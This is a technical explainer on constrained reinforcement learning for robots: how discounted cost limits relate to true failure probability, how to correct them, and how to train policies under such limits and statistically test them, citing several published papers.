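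More often, γ is unrelated to when missions end. Mestres and colleagues report that a discount factor below 1, together with a smoothed version of their cost, worked better in practice than their undiscounted constraint. That is a legitimate reason to discount during training, but a γ chosen this way doesn't reflect how long the real mission lasts.

A discount factor chosen this way can imply a short mission when the robot chooses actions often. Their humanoid robot chooses an action 50 times a second in episodes of 10 seconds. At γ = 0.99, the random mission would last 2 seconds on average, and only 0.7% of such missions would reach the last step of the episode. Doubling the control rate without changing γ would halve the average to 1 second, although the robot's task would be the same. To keep the average at 2 seconds, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.995.

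### Correcting the limit

The simplest correction is to leave the cost undiscounted, as Geibel and Wysotzki do in their constraint. They could not use an existing algorithm for problems with two criteria (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1999), partly because it requires both discount factors to be below 1. When the software or the theory imposes such a requirement, the designer has to change the cost limit instead.

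The correction follows from the smallest weight that a failure within the mission can have. Every failure within T transitions has a weight of at least γ^(T−1), so D is at least γ^(T−1) times the probability of such a failure. Rearranging gives

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ D / γ^(T−1)

To guarantee a failure probability of at most δ over T steps, the designer therefore limits D to δ·γ^(T−1). The factor 1/γ^(T−1), by which the failure probability can exceed D, depends mostly on the product T(1 − γ):

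| Discount factor γ | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | about 23,000 | about 4 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 0.9999 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

When the random mission has the same average length as the real one, the factor is about 2.7. To reduce it to 1.1, the random mission has to average about ten times the length of the real one.

No smaller factor would be valid for every policy, because if a robot fails on transition T in a share δ of its runs and never fails otherwise, D is exactly δ·γ^(T−1). For most other policies, the corrected limit is too strict. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a 1% risk limit becomes a limit of 0.00000044 on D. A robot with a constant hazard meets that limit only if its hazard is below about 1 in 229 million per step, although a hazard of 1 in 99,500 would keep its failure probability at 1%.

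The designer should also sum costs only up to the end of the mission, T. An infinite sum would include failures after T, which the limit was not meant to cover. If the sum ends at T, the failure probability is between D and D/γ^(T−1).

An upper bound much closer to the truth is available if the chance that the first failure falls on transition t never rises as t increases. A robot with a constant hazard satisfies this condition, because fewer robots are left to fail at each step. The discount weights fall over time as well, and a standard inequality for two decreasing sequences, Chebyshev's sum inequality, gives

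P(τ ≤ T) ≤ D · T(1 − γ) / (1 − γ^T)

At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000 the factor is 10 instead of 23,000. For the example robot, whose true failure probability over 1,000 steps is 9.5%, the bounds are:

| γ | D over 1,000 steps | Upper bound for any policy | Upper bound if failures don't become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99% | none | 9.9% |
| 0.999 | 6.1% | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.9999 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 9.5% |

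The bound in the last column is useful for judging a finished policy whose hazard the designer understands. It is risky as a training constraint because training may produce a policy that postpones its dangerous actions, and then the condition no longer holds.

Giving later failures a higher cost can also cancel the discount exactly. If entering the failure set on transition t costs 1/γ^(t−1), every failure has a discounted cost of 1, and the expected total again equals the failure probability. The state has to include the time because the cost depends on it. At γ = 0.99, a failure on transition 1,000 costs about 23,000, so rare late failures dominate any estimate from simulated runs. The method is therefore practical only when T(1 − γ) is small.

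### The same correction in two published theorems

Paternain and colleagues prove a version for tasks without an end, as a companion to their theorem on missions of fixed length. The designer picks a time T, and the constraint requires a discounted average of safety high enough that

expected discounted number of unsafe steps ≤ γ^T · δ

According to their Theorem 2, every policy that satisfies this constraint stays in the safe set up to time T with probability at least 1 − δ. The constraint is the corrected limit with a count of unsafe steps in place of the entry cost. The exponent is T instead of T − 1 because they start counting at the initial state.

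The guarantee applies only through step T. With γ = 0.99, δ = 1% and T = 999, which covers 1,000 states, the constraint still allows a policy that, on every run, is unsafe at every step from 1,916 onward, because the discounted sum of those unsafe steps is less than the permitted total.

Paternain and colleagues correctly describe the safe period as arbitrarily long, but the requirement becomes exponentially stricter as T grows. Their theorem guarantees that some policy can satisfy the constraint if there is a policy whose probability of ever being unsafe is at most γ^T(1 − γ)δ. With the same figures, this limit is about 4 in a billion over an endless run. A robot with any fixed minimum risk of failure per step can't meet it. The constraint may still be satisfiable, since an unsafe step in the distant future adds almost nothing to the discounted count, but the theorem no longer guarantees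 it.

In Appendix A of their paper, Mestres and colleagues consider fixed-length missions in which the designer discounts without tightening the limit. They still subtract an allowance of δ/(T + 1) from the cost at every state, but the discount now shrinks both the costs and the allowances. They prove that the failure probability is then at most δ·κ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^k over k = 0, 1, …, T.

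They summarise the excess over δ as being of order δT(1 − γ), which is about 10 percentage points when δ = 1%, γ = 0.99 and T = 999. However, this summary is valid only as γ approaches 1 for a fixed T, and it omits a factor of 1/γ^T. In this example κ is about 2,293, so the bound on the failure probability is 2,293%, which is uninformative. Their simpler bound on the excess, δT(1 − γ)/(2γ^T), is about 50 times larger.

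| γ | κ for 1,000 states | Bound on the failure probability at δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,293 | none |
| 0.999 | 1.72 | 1.72% |
| 0.9999 | 1.05 | 1.05% |

No proof could supply the missing bound at γ = 0.99, because the constraint allows a policy that fails in every run. The allowances add up to a discounted total of about 0.001, and a single unsafe step on transition 688 has a discounted cost slightly below that. A policy can therefore enter the unsafe set on transition 688 of every run, leave immediately, and still satisfy the constraint.

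The factor κ is smaller than the 23,000 in the earlier table because discounting has already reduced the total allowance to a tenth of δ. For designers who need the full guarantee, Mestres and colleagues divide the allowance at each state by κ. This gives the same limit as Theorem 2, γ^T·δ, on the discounted number of unsafe steps. They acknowledge that their guarantee is loose compared with the safety their robots achieved. The smoothed cost they use in practice adds a little cost in safe states near the boundary, which makes the constraint somewhat stricter, but not enough to make up for a factor in the thousands.

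### Raising the discount factor towards 1

The weight of any given failure approaches 1 as γ does. If the sum stops at T, D therefore rises towards P(τ ≤ T), and a designer who knows the mission length can choose γ in advance. With γ = 0.9999 and T = 1,000, D understates the failure probability by at most about 10%, whatever the system or policy.

If the sum has no end, D rises towards the probability of ever failing as γ approaches 1. For the example robot, D is 0.99% at γ = 0.99, 9.1% at 0.999, 50% at 0.9999 and 91% at 0.99999. The value at 0.999 happens to be close to the 9.5% risk over 1,000 steps, but raising γ further makes the match worse. A designer who keeps increasing γ for safety ends up limiting the risk over an endless mission, and a robot with a minimum hazard can't meet any such limit below 1.

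For an endless span, moreover, no value of γ below 1 is high enough for every system. Take a robot that has to choose between two routes. Route A has a 1% chance of destroying it on the first transition and no risk afterwards. Route B has a hazard of 1 in 10,000 on every step forever, so the robot is certain to fail eventually. At γ = 0.99 their discounted costs are

A: 0.0100

B: 0.0099

and the discounted cost favours the route with certain failure. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the cost of B to 0.091 and corrects the ranking. But if the hazard on B is 1 in 100,000, its cost at γ = 0.999 is 0.0099, and the ranking is wrong again.

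Alur and colleagues prove a much stronger result, which applies to every way of assigning rewards and not just to an entry cost. The designer may even use a reward machine, which is a reward function with its own memory, such as a failure flag. Their Theorem 1 concerns a task in which the agent should maximise the probability of reaching a goal. It exhibits a set of four states for which any choice of rewards and discount factor leads to the wrong policy under some transition probabilities. The argument is a contest in which the designer moves first:

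1. The designer fixes the rewards and γ without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent can take a direct route to the goal or enter a waiting state.
2. In one possible world, the direct route always reaches the goal and the waiting state never does. To get the right policy there, the rewards must give the direct route a lead.
3. Because of the discount, everything after some step t has too little weight to overturn that lead.
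4. Now the waiting state releases the agent to the goal with a tiny probability per step. The agent will reach the goal with probability 1, but it is so unlikely to do so before step t that its discounted reward barely changes.
5. Finally, the direct route gets a small chance of never reaching the goal, too small to cancel its lead. Waiting is now the better policy, but the discounted reward still favours the direct route.

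Alur and colleagues note that the proof is easy to modify for tasks in which the agent should avoid unsafe states forever. They also show that a long-run average reward preserves the best policies for such tasks, which agrees with the earlier result for a per-step cost after permanent failure. Routes A and B illustrate the modified proof.

A large enough discount factor does exist for any single system with finitely many states. Alur and colleagues restate a theorem to this effect for a broad class of tasks, including safety. But the required factor depends on the transition probabilities, which are usually unknown in reinforcement learning, so the designer can't tell whether a given factor is large enough.

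Routes A and B show how close to 1 that value can be. If A fails at once with probability q and B has a hazard h on every step, the ranking is right only if

1 − γ < h(1 − q) / (q(1 − h))

If q is 1%, 1 − γ must be less than about 99 times the hazard. A hazard of 1 in a million requires γ above 0.9999, and a hazard of 1 in 100 million requires γ above 0.999999.

Even a small model with no rare events can contain such a hazard. Suppose the robot fails after 30 slips in a row, each with a probability of one half. It lasts about 2.1 billion steps on average, and γ has to exceed about 0.99999995 for the ranking to be right. Each additional slip needed for failure halves the largest allowable gap between γ and 1.

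An owner might reasonably object that a robot that lasts two billion steps is safe enough, and that it's wrong to rank robots by certain failure in the distant future. Discounted cost also has an advantage over the probability of failure in an endless run. A hazard of zero and a hazard of one in a billion per step are almost impossible to tell apart by experiment, yet they give eventual failure probabilities of 0 and 100%. The discounted cost at γ = 0.99 changes only from 0 to one in 10 million.

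Alur and colleagues show that this sensitivity limits what algorithms can learn. For discounted rewards, some algorithms will, with high probability, output a clearly inferior policy only a limited number of times, and one can calculate that limit in advance from the size of the problem and the accuracy required. They prove that no algorithm can offer the same guarantee for staying safe forever, because two systems with opposite best policies can produce identical data for any length of time.

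A fixed mission length avoids this difficulty without discounting. If the designer's estimate of the hazard is off by one in a billion on every step, the estimated failure probability over 1,000 steps is off by at most one in a million.

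## Computing or learning a policy under the constraint

After defining the cost correctly, the designer must find the policy that earns the most reward within the limit. A linear program can solve small problems exactly when the transition probabilities are known. For larger problems, most methods add a penalty for failure and adjust its size, or learn from simulated runs.

### A linear program over visit counts

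Suppose a robot makes a delivery in two legs. On each leg it can take a safe detour or a shortcut beside a walkway. The shortcut saves 5 minutes but has a 2% chance that the robot strays into the walkway. The owner counts the first stray as the failure and limits its probability to 1%. The robot continues the delivery after straying. If the state includes a failure flag, the robot has to choose a route in three situations: on leg 1, on leg 2 with the flag off, and on leg 2 with the flag on.

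The unknowns of the program are expected visit counts. Each is the average number of times per mission that the robot is in a given situation and takes a given action. Write s1, s2 and s3 for the shortcut in the three situations and d1, d2 and d3 for the detour. The program is

maximise 5 · (s1 + s2 + s3)

subject to

s1 + d1 = 1

s2 + d2 = d1 + 0.98 · s1

s3 + d3 = 0.02 · s1

0.02 · (s1 + s2) ≤ 0.01

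with no count below zero. The three equations make the robot leave each situation as often as it arrives there. The last line limits the expected entry cost. It omits s3 because a robot with its flag on can't fail for the first time again.

The solution is s1 = d1 = 0.5, d2 = 0.99 and s3 = 0.01, with the other counts at zero. Dividing each count by the total for its situation gives the policy. The robot takes the first shortcut on half of its missions. On leg 2 it takes the detour, or the second shortcut if it has already strayed. This saves 2.55 minutes on average, with a failure probability of exactly 1%. Taking the risk on leg 2 instead would save only 2.5 minutes, because only a failure on leg 1 frees the robot to use the second shortcut.

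The entry cost always has a finite sum, but visit counts may be infinite. In a task without a fixed end, the safe course is to ensure that every policy reaches an absorbing state within a finite average number of steps, and to leave the absorbing states out of the program. If the robot can instead wait in some state indefinitely, the number of waits appears on both sides of that state's equation and cancels. The program can then set that number to any value, even for a state that the robot never visits, and if waiting earns any reward, the program has no maximum. A fixed mission length, with the time included in the state, prevents this.

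### A price on failure

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price λ on each failure and maximises

expected reward − λ · (P(failure) − δ)

For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward falls by λ when the robot first fails. After solving it, or at least improving the policy, the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (P(failure) − δ))

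where α is a step size. The price rises while the risk is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the two-leg example, the best policy depends on the price as follows:

| Price per failure, in minutes | Best policy | Failure probability | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 250 | both shortcuts | 3.96% | 10 |
| 250 to 255 | first shortcut, and the second only after straying | 2% | 5.1 |
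| above 255 | both detours | 0% | 0 |

The right penalty for failure is 255 minutes, where the last two policies are equally good. Using each on half of the missions gives the linear program's solution. The penalty also measures how much time a looser limit would save, so raising δ from 1% to 1.1% would save another 0.255 minutes per delivery.

No single policy in the table has a risk of 1%, so as the Lagrange multiplier settles towards 255, the algorithm keeps alternating between a policy that fails on 2% of missions and one that never fails. This is consistent with the guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove for their Lagrangian algorithm, which is that the limit holds on average over the training iterations. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of the multiplier, but in their experiments it takes one gradient step before changing the multiplier.

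A designer who keeps only the last policy may thus have the 2% risk. Drawing one of the saved policies at random before every mission brings the risk back to the average. It does not help to draw one policy for the whole fleet and keep it, since the fleet may then use the riskier policy on every mission.

Chen and colleagues update the Lagrange multiplier after each simulated run. With δ at 1%, a failed run raises the multiplier by 99 times as much as a safe run lowers it, so the multiplier stays constant on average when one run in a hundred fails.

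As with the two routes earlier, the failure probability can't be inferred from a fixed penalty alone. In the two-leg example, a penalty of 249 minutes leads to a risk of 3.96%, and a penalty of 251 minutes leads to a risk of 2%. The relationship between penalty and risk also changes with the task. If each shortcut saved 10 minutes, the thresholds would double to 500 and 510 minutes, and a penalty of 260 minutes, which previously prevented all failures, would allow a risk of 3.96%.

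Otsubo, in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, makes the same criticism of an earlier planning model, saying the link between its finite penalty and the failure probability "is not clear". Mestres and colleagues ran into the problem when training a simulated humanoid to squat. An ordinary algorithm with the right penalty weight did about as well as their constrained method, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

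### Discounting the reward but not the failure

If the designer discounts only the reward, the penalty for a failure is λ whenever it happens, while a reward on step t is multiplied by γ^t. Safety therefore becomes more important relative to reward as the mission goes on.

Suppose a robot repeatedly passes a shortcut that gives 5 units of reward but carries a 2% risk of failure, and the penalty for failure is 200 units. The penalty is not discounted, so the expected penalty for taking the shortcut is 4 units at every step. At γ = 0.99, the discounted reward stays above 4 only through step 22. The best policy therefore takes the shortcut through step 22 and avoids it afterwards, even though the environment has not changed.

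A stationary policy can't observe time, so it has to behave the same way on early and late visits. Training data from early visits push the policy toward the shortcut and data from late visits push it toward the detour, so it may swing between them as the mix of data changes. The designer can avoid this by leaving the reward undiscounted as well, or by adding time or the current value of γ^t to the state.

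### A method for missions without an end

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* adds that value to the state, along with two binary variables:

- ξ is the failure flag with its values reversed.
- ψ is the entry cost for the current step.
- φ starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of γ on every step.

The constraint is that the expected sum of ψ is at most δ. The method minimises a running cost instead of maximising a reward. For a given price λ, the cost of each step is

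φ · (running cost) + λ · ψ

and the algorithm adds these up without any further discounting. The discount now affects only the running cost, and standard dynamic programming can find the best policy as a function of the enlarged state.

The constraint no longer matters after the first violation, which allows training in two stages. One neural network learns the lowest achievable cost without the constraint. A second network learns the cost before any violation and takes the penalty λ as an input, so it covers a range of penalties. For a given starting state, the designer then searches for the right λ, and the controller uses it for the entire run, looking one step ahead at a time.

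An endless mission can meet a limit only if its risk dies away, and the paper gives a condition under which this happens even with unbounded noise. In a simple case, the controller reduces the expected squared distance from the target by at least a factor ρ on every step, and the system is unsafe only when its squared distance is at least a. The risk over the endless run is then at most

(squared starting distance) / (a · (1 − ρ))

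With ρ = 0.9 and a = 1, a system that starts at a distance of 0.03 has a lifetime risk of at most 0.9%. The condition would fail if the noise stayed equally strong near the target.

In the paper's test, a simulated vehicle has to drive around a rectangular obstacle to reach a target, with a risk limit of 10%. From one starting point, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs with the paper's method, at an average cost of 528 and 0.01 seconds per decision. With model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again, it hit the obstacle in 17% of runs, at a cost of 672 and 2.94 seconds per decision. This was a weak baseline, however, because the controller planned with only 25 samples of the noise and often reached a 10-second time limit near the obstacle.

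The learned controller was less reliable from other starting points. In tests of 185 starting points, with 500 runs from each, it exceeded the limit from 17, and from the worst of these it hit the obstacle on about 71% of runs. The paper attributes this to approximation errors and too few training samples near the obstacle. The theory guarantees that an exact solution stays within the limit, but a trained network only approximates that solution.

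Proposition 4 also looks too strong. According to the proposition, adjusting the penalty on risk leads to a single deterministic policy that is optimal and within the limit. The proof assumes that the risks of successive policies converge, but in the two-leg example they alternate between 0 and 2%. The only deterministic policy within a 1% limit in that example takes both detours and saves no time, while the best randomized policy saves 2.55 minutes.

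### Shortest paths that may never arrive

Otsubo studies a robot that has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, using any policy with a failure probability of at most δ. A run fails if the robot never reaches the goal, whether it crashes or circles forever. In several earlier models, the robot instead minimises the failure probability first and then minimises cost among the policies that achieve this minimum, so it would drive for an extra hour to reduce its risk by one in a million.

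Otsubo measures that probability by assigning a cost of 1 to every step the robot spends outside the goal and taking the long-run average. This average is hard to combine with a total travel cost, so the method replaces it with a discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ. This scaled sum is 1 − γ^n if the robot reaches the goal at step n, and 1 if it never arrives. Its expected value is at least the failure probability, so any policy that keeps the expected value below δ also keeps the failure probability below δ.

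Unlike discounting the entry cost, which makes a limit too loose, discounting this cost makes the limit too strict, because every run incurs it on early steps before it can arrive. The effect is large unless γ is very close to 1. At γ = 0.99, a robot that always arrives at step 20 has an expected sum of 0.18, so it violates a 1% limit even though it never fails. It meets the limit only if γ is at least about 0.9995.

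To find a policy, Otsubo sets a target c for the expected travel cost. Writing L for the discounted failure measure, a policy satisfies both requirements exactly when the larger of

travel cost and (c/δ) · L

is at most c. One can treat this as a game in which an opponent picks whichever of the two quantities is larger and the policy tries to keep it small. The smallest c at which the policy can succeed is the lowest achievable travel cost. The answer is a mixed policy, meaning a lottery over deterministic policies that the robot draws once before setting off. In the two-leg example, the robot would toss a coin at the depot to decide whether to take the first shortcut.

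This version stops counting travel cost once the goal is out of reach, so failing early can lower the total, much as driving off the loading dock did. Otsubo's alternative objective averages travel cost over successful runs only.

### Estimating the gradient

Most learning algorithms adjust a policy's parameters, θ, in the direction of a gradient. Chen and colleagues suggest that designers prefer cumulative limits partly because no gradient expression for the probability of a safe run was readily available. An entry cost makes the probability an expected sum, so the standard gradient formula applies.

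Let C be the total entry cost of a run, which is 0 or 1. The failure probability is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability times its C. Changing θ changes only the probabilities of the runs. The gradient of a run's probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm is a sum of terms for the actions and terms for the transitions. Only the action terms depend on θ, so

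∇P(failure) = E[C · (sum of ∇ log π(action | state) over the run)]

where π(action | state) is the policy's probability of that action. An algorithm can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over simulated runs, without knowing the transition probabilities. Mestres and colleagues prove this likelihood-ratio identity for any bounded function of the run. They also show that one can subtract from C a baseline that depends only on what happened before each action. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can reduce its noise.

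Rare failures make the gradient estimate noisy. Suppose the two-leg robot takes the first shortcut with probability θ and otherwise always takes the detour until it strays. Its failure probability is 0.02θ, so the true gradient is 0.02. At θ = 0.5, each failed run contributes 2 to the average and every other run contributes 0. A batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimate is zero. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true gradient takes about 9,900 runs. In examples like this one, the number of runs needed is roughly 100 divided by the failure probability, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million risk.

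Chen and colleagues' basic formula averages over the wholly safe runs instead. It has the same expected value but is much noisier when failures are rare, because 99% of the runs contribute either 2 or −2, which almost cancel. Reaching the same precision takes about 990,000 runs. A baseline of 1 converts this formula into the other, so the designer can remove the extra noise without more runs.

Their improved version replaces the outcome of each run with a learned estimate of the probability of staying safe from the current step onwards. The policy can then learn from a near miss, since driving close to the walkway lowers that probability even if the robot never strays. They prove that this reduces variance for a simplified expression without the ∇ log π terms, and describe the claim for the full expression as an intuition. If the learned estimate is wrong, the gradient is less noisy but biased.

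### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues train a policy without putting a penalty weight on the cost. Each update starts by calculating the step that a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), would take. If the estimated cost is below its limit, the step may raise it by only part of the remaining gap. If the estimated cost is above the limit, the step must reduce it. When the PPO step would break these rules, the method takes the closest step that follows them.

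They tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, training both in simulation with 10-second episodes. Giving each run a single cost of 0 or 1 "tends to stall learning", possibly because that cost is so sparse, so they used the smoothed, discounted per-step cost mentioned earlier, with γ at 0.99 and δ at 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone.

| Task | Unsafe when | Parallel simulations | Training steps |
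|---|---|---|---|
| Squatting | base is below 0.4 m | 4,096 | 590 million |
| Crawling | base or head is above 0.2 m | 4,096 | 790 million |
| Walking | base is below 0.67 m, the body tilts too far or the centre of pressure leaves the support area | 2,048 | 520 million |
| Drone flight | within 0.1 m of an obstacle or the arena edge | 8,192 | 790 million |

In simulation, the constrained policies broke the safety conditions in far fewer episodes than plain PPO and earned similar rewards. On the squatting task, the method also beat constrained policy optimisation, an established algorithm, on both safety and reward. A Lagrangian version of PPO earned about the same reward but was less safe. For the drone, plain PPO's reward included safety penalties, and increasing them made training unstable.

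The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles. This is good evidence that the method works on hardware, but the paper gives no failure rate for the real robots, so it doesn't show that they met the 10% and 5% limits.

The paper also proves that, with high probability, the constraint violation stays small throughout training. It acknowledges that the experiments do not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, including those on the step size and the number of simulated runs. The number of runs is far too small. The walking policy has about 41,000 parameters between its hidden layers alone. With that many parameters, if each component of a run's gradient estimate is between −1 and 1, a sampling error of 0.1 with 99% confidence requires about 136 million runs for a single update. The experiment used 2,048 simulations of 32 steps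 each.

The theorem's bound also includes the bias of the estimates, and the authors have no tight figure for it. Their gradients rely on learned cost estimates, repeated updates on the same data and a common shortcut that omits part of the discounting. The analysis also assumes a fixed constraint, but in the crawling task they lowered the height limit from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training.

### Coding errors that change the constraint

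Three common errors make the program enforce a different constraint from the one written down. The training algorithm in the appendix of Mestres and colleagues' paper shows where each can occur.

The first is to train on discounted costs and report undiscounted ones. If the policy update discounts but the Lagrange multiplier update uses the true failure rate, the multiplier may climb without making the robot safer, because postponing the danger lowers the discounted cost. If both updates discount, training can satisfy the discounted limit while the logged risk is much higher. Mestres and colleagues discount in the estimator and plot the share of episodes with at least one violation. However, their estimator averages over every step of the recorded data. If those data cover all parts of the episode evenly, late violations count about as much as early ones, which avoids much of the problem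 in their discounted formula.

Another error is to treat a time limit as a safe ending. The future cost is zero when a simulation stops at the real end of the mission, but if it stops only because the program has collected enough data, the robot may be about to fall. In that case, the program should add an estimate of the cost still to come. The published algorithm instead sets this cost to zero after every segment of 24 or 32 steps. On the squatting task, it therefore counts only the costs in the next quarter of a second, on average, against each action. On the drone, the smoothed cost partly compensates because it includes the predicted distance to obstacles over the next half second.

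The third error involves resets. Simulators often restart a run automatically when it ends, which also clears the failure flag. If the program calculates the entry cost as the change in the flag and reads the flag after the reset, it misses a failure on the last transition. It also cancels a failure from earlier in the run, because the flag drops from 1 to 0 and produces a cost of −1. Clearing the flag in the middle of a mission causes overcounting instead, because one run can then fail several times. The published algorithm has no flag, but it records where each run ends and doesn't count costs after a reset toward the run before it.

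A short test catches most of these errors. The designer feeds the training code four scripted runs: one that fails on the first transition, one that fails on the last, one that fails halfway and stays unsafe, and one that never fails. The code should use total costs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, respectively.

### Replanning without renewing the allowance

Many controllers replan during a mission. If a controller applies the full limit δ to the remaining mission every time, the total risk can exceed δ. In the two-leg example, the original plan spends the entire 1% on the first leg. If the robot reaches leg 2 without straying and solves the problem again with a new 1% limit, it takes the second shortcut half of the time. The failure probability for the whole delivery is then

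1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

The controller has to subtract the risk it has already taken, even though nothing went wrong. If the first part of the mission had a failure probability of r, the limit for the rest, given that the robot has survived so far, is

(δ − r) / (1 − r)

With δ = 1% and r = 0.6%, about 0.4% remains. In the two-leg example r equals δ, so nothing remains, even for a robot whose coin toss sent it on the first detour. That robot took no risk itself, but under the plan, its share of the allowance had already gone to the robots that took the shortcut.

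The formula gives an average over everything that might have happened by the time of the replan, and a good plan may divide the allowance unequally. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a gust early in a flight, after which even the safest route has a 5% risk. In calm air, the planned route has a 0.4% risk. The overall risk is

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.4% = 0.86%

which is within a 1% limit. A controller that applies a fresh 1% limit after the gust finds no acceptable route. In calm air it accepts up to 1%, and if it then takes the safest route whenever there is a gust, the overall risk can reach 1.4%. The original plan therefore has to specify an allowance for each outcome, and the controller has to carry the relevant one forward as part of its state.

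Keeping the failure penalty λ fixed is often simpler. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* calculates λ from the starting state and uses it throughout the run. Recalculating λ from the current state at each step, with the same δ, would allow a failure probability of δ afresh each time. If two policies are equally good at the chosen λ, the robot also has to keep following the one it drew at the start.

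## Checking that a finished policy meets the risk limit

A reviewer usually receives a policy with a claimed expected cost, such as 0.008 against a limit of 0.01. The reviewer can find out what that number means by asking the seven questions in the table, in order. The last column of each row assumes that the other six questions have the answers needed.

| Question | Answer needed | What the number means otherwise |
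|---|---|---|
| Which event has a cost? | The owner's catastrophe | If near misses also cost 1, it is an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. If some catastrophes cost nothing, it omits them. |
| Does a failure cost 1 once or at every step? | Once, on entry | With a cost at every unsafe step, it is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least the failure probability. |
| What happens after a failure? | The run ends or a flag stays on | If the robot can fail again at a further cost, it is the expected number of failures. |
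| What is the discount factor? | 1 | Below 1, it is the probability of failing before a random end, on average 1/(1 − γ) steps away. |
| What span does the sum cover? | One whole deployment | Over fewer steps, it covers only failures in those steps. As a long-run average with restarts, it is a failure rate per step. |
| Which starting states does it cover? | The mix found in deployment | With another mix, it is the average for that mix. If it is the worst value from a list of starts, it bounds the risk from each of them. |
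| What is the limit? | δ, the risk the owner accepts | If a failure costs k, the failure probability is at most the limit divided by k. A limit of 1 or more on a count gives no bound. |

A discounted count of unsafe steps may be above or below the failure probability, because its two errors work in opposite directions.

Even with the right answers, the number is only an estimate, and the reviewer needs to know whether it comes from test runs or a learned model.

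### Running whole missions

The most direct check is to stop training, run the policy on n whole missions, and record whether each one fails and, if so, on which transition. The starting states should occur in the same proportions as in deployment.

If the failure probability is p and the missions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To have 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, the reviewer needs enough missions that a policy with p = 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of a clean test:

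0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

So the test needs 2,995 clean missions, or 29,956 for a limit of 0.01%. The number is roughly 3 divided by the limit. The documentation for reliability, a Python library for reliability engineering, gives the same 2,995 for testing a batch of parts.

If some missions fail, the reviewer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, this is the largest failure probability that would still give a 5% chance of that many failures or fewer. Showing that a policy meets a 1% limit then takes 299 missions with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose this bound for policies that a supplier delivers as a black box. They calculate that a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, or 306 with ten.

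Other formulas can mislead when failures are rare. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero if there are no failures, however short the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages, is valid but weak: after 2,995 missions without a failure, its upper bound on the failure probability is still 2.2%. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends Clopper–Pearson as a safe default for pass-or-fail results.

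The reviewer has to fix the number of missions in advance, because extending a failed test until the bound falls below the limit gives a bad policy extra chances to pass. Testing many policies also makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If 20 candidates each fail on exactly 0.1% of missions, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 2,995 missions without a failure. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 20 corrects for this, but each candidate must then complete 5,989 missions without a failure.

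A good policy can also fail the test. If the limit is 0.1%, a policy with a failure probability of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 missions without a failure. Constrained training tends to use the whole risk allowance, so a policy trained to the same 1% limit that the reviewer tests may well sit at the limit, where it has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is better to train to a tighter limit and plan a longer test. In a test of 2,000 missions that allows up to 12 failures, a policy with a 0.5% failure probability passes about 79% of the time, and one with a 1% failure probability about 4% of the time.

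The result applies only to the conditions of the test. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of a simulated navigation task with each of several policies. The best policy exceeded its safety budget in 2.1% of episodes. With random sensor noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range, the share rose to 11.2%. The budget was a total cost of 100 per episode, so these figures are not the probability of a single unsafe step. They also count an episode as failed if the policy doesn't complete the task, because a policy could otherwise look safe by ending its episodes early.

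### Why a learned cost estimate is not a test

Many training algorithms include a critic, a neural network that estimates the future cost from each state. The critic's estimate for the starting state needs no extra runs, but it may be too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics of two established algorithms with average costs over 1,000 episodes, and found that the critics consistently underestimated costs during training.

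The cause is that the algorithm looks for actions with low estimated cost, and so favours actions whose cost it has underestimated. Suppose two routes each have a 1% risk, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. Each estimate is right on average. But if the algorithm always picks the route with the lower estimate, the average estimate for the chosen route is

0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 1.5% = 0.75%

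although the true risk is still 1%.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same bias in policies trained on recorded data. According to the paper, errors in estimated reward are harmless if the actions are still ranked correctly, but underestimating cost can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. Its remedy is to train several critics and use a cautious upper estimate of the cost. This is sensible in training, but the estimate isn't a confidence bound on the failure probability, because all the critics may share the same error. For example, if the data contain no battery fires, none of the critics is likely to predict one.

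The critics that Gao and colleagues use also estimate a discounted cost, so even a perfectly accurate critic would understate the risk of late failures. Critics are still useful for finding dangerous situations to test.

### Tests shorter than the mission

After 2,995 runs of 100 steps without a failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of robots fail within 100 steps. The runs give no information about later steps, and would look the same even if every robot's battery died on step 600. The share of failures in short runs is only a lower bound on the share in full missions, so it can't show that the policy meets a safety limit, which requires an upper bound.

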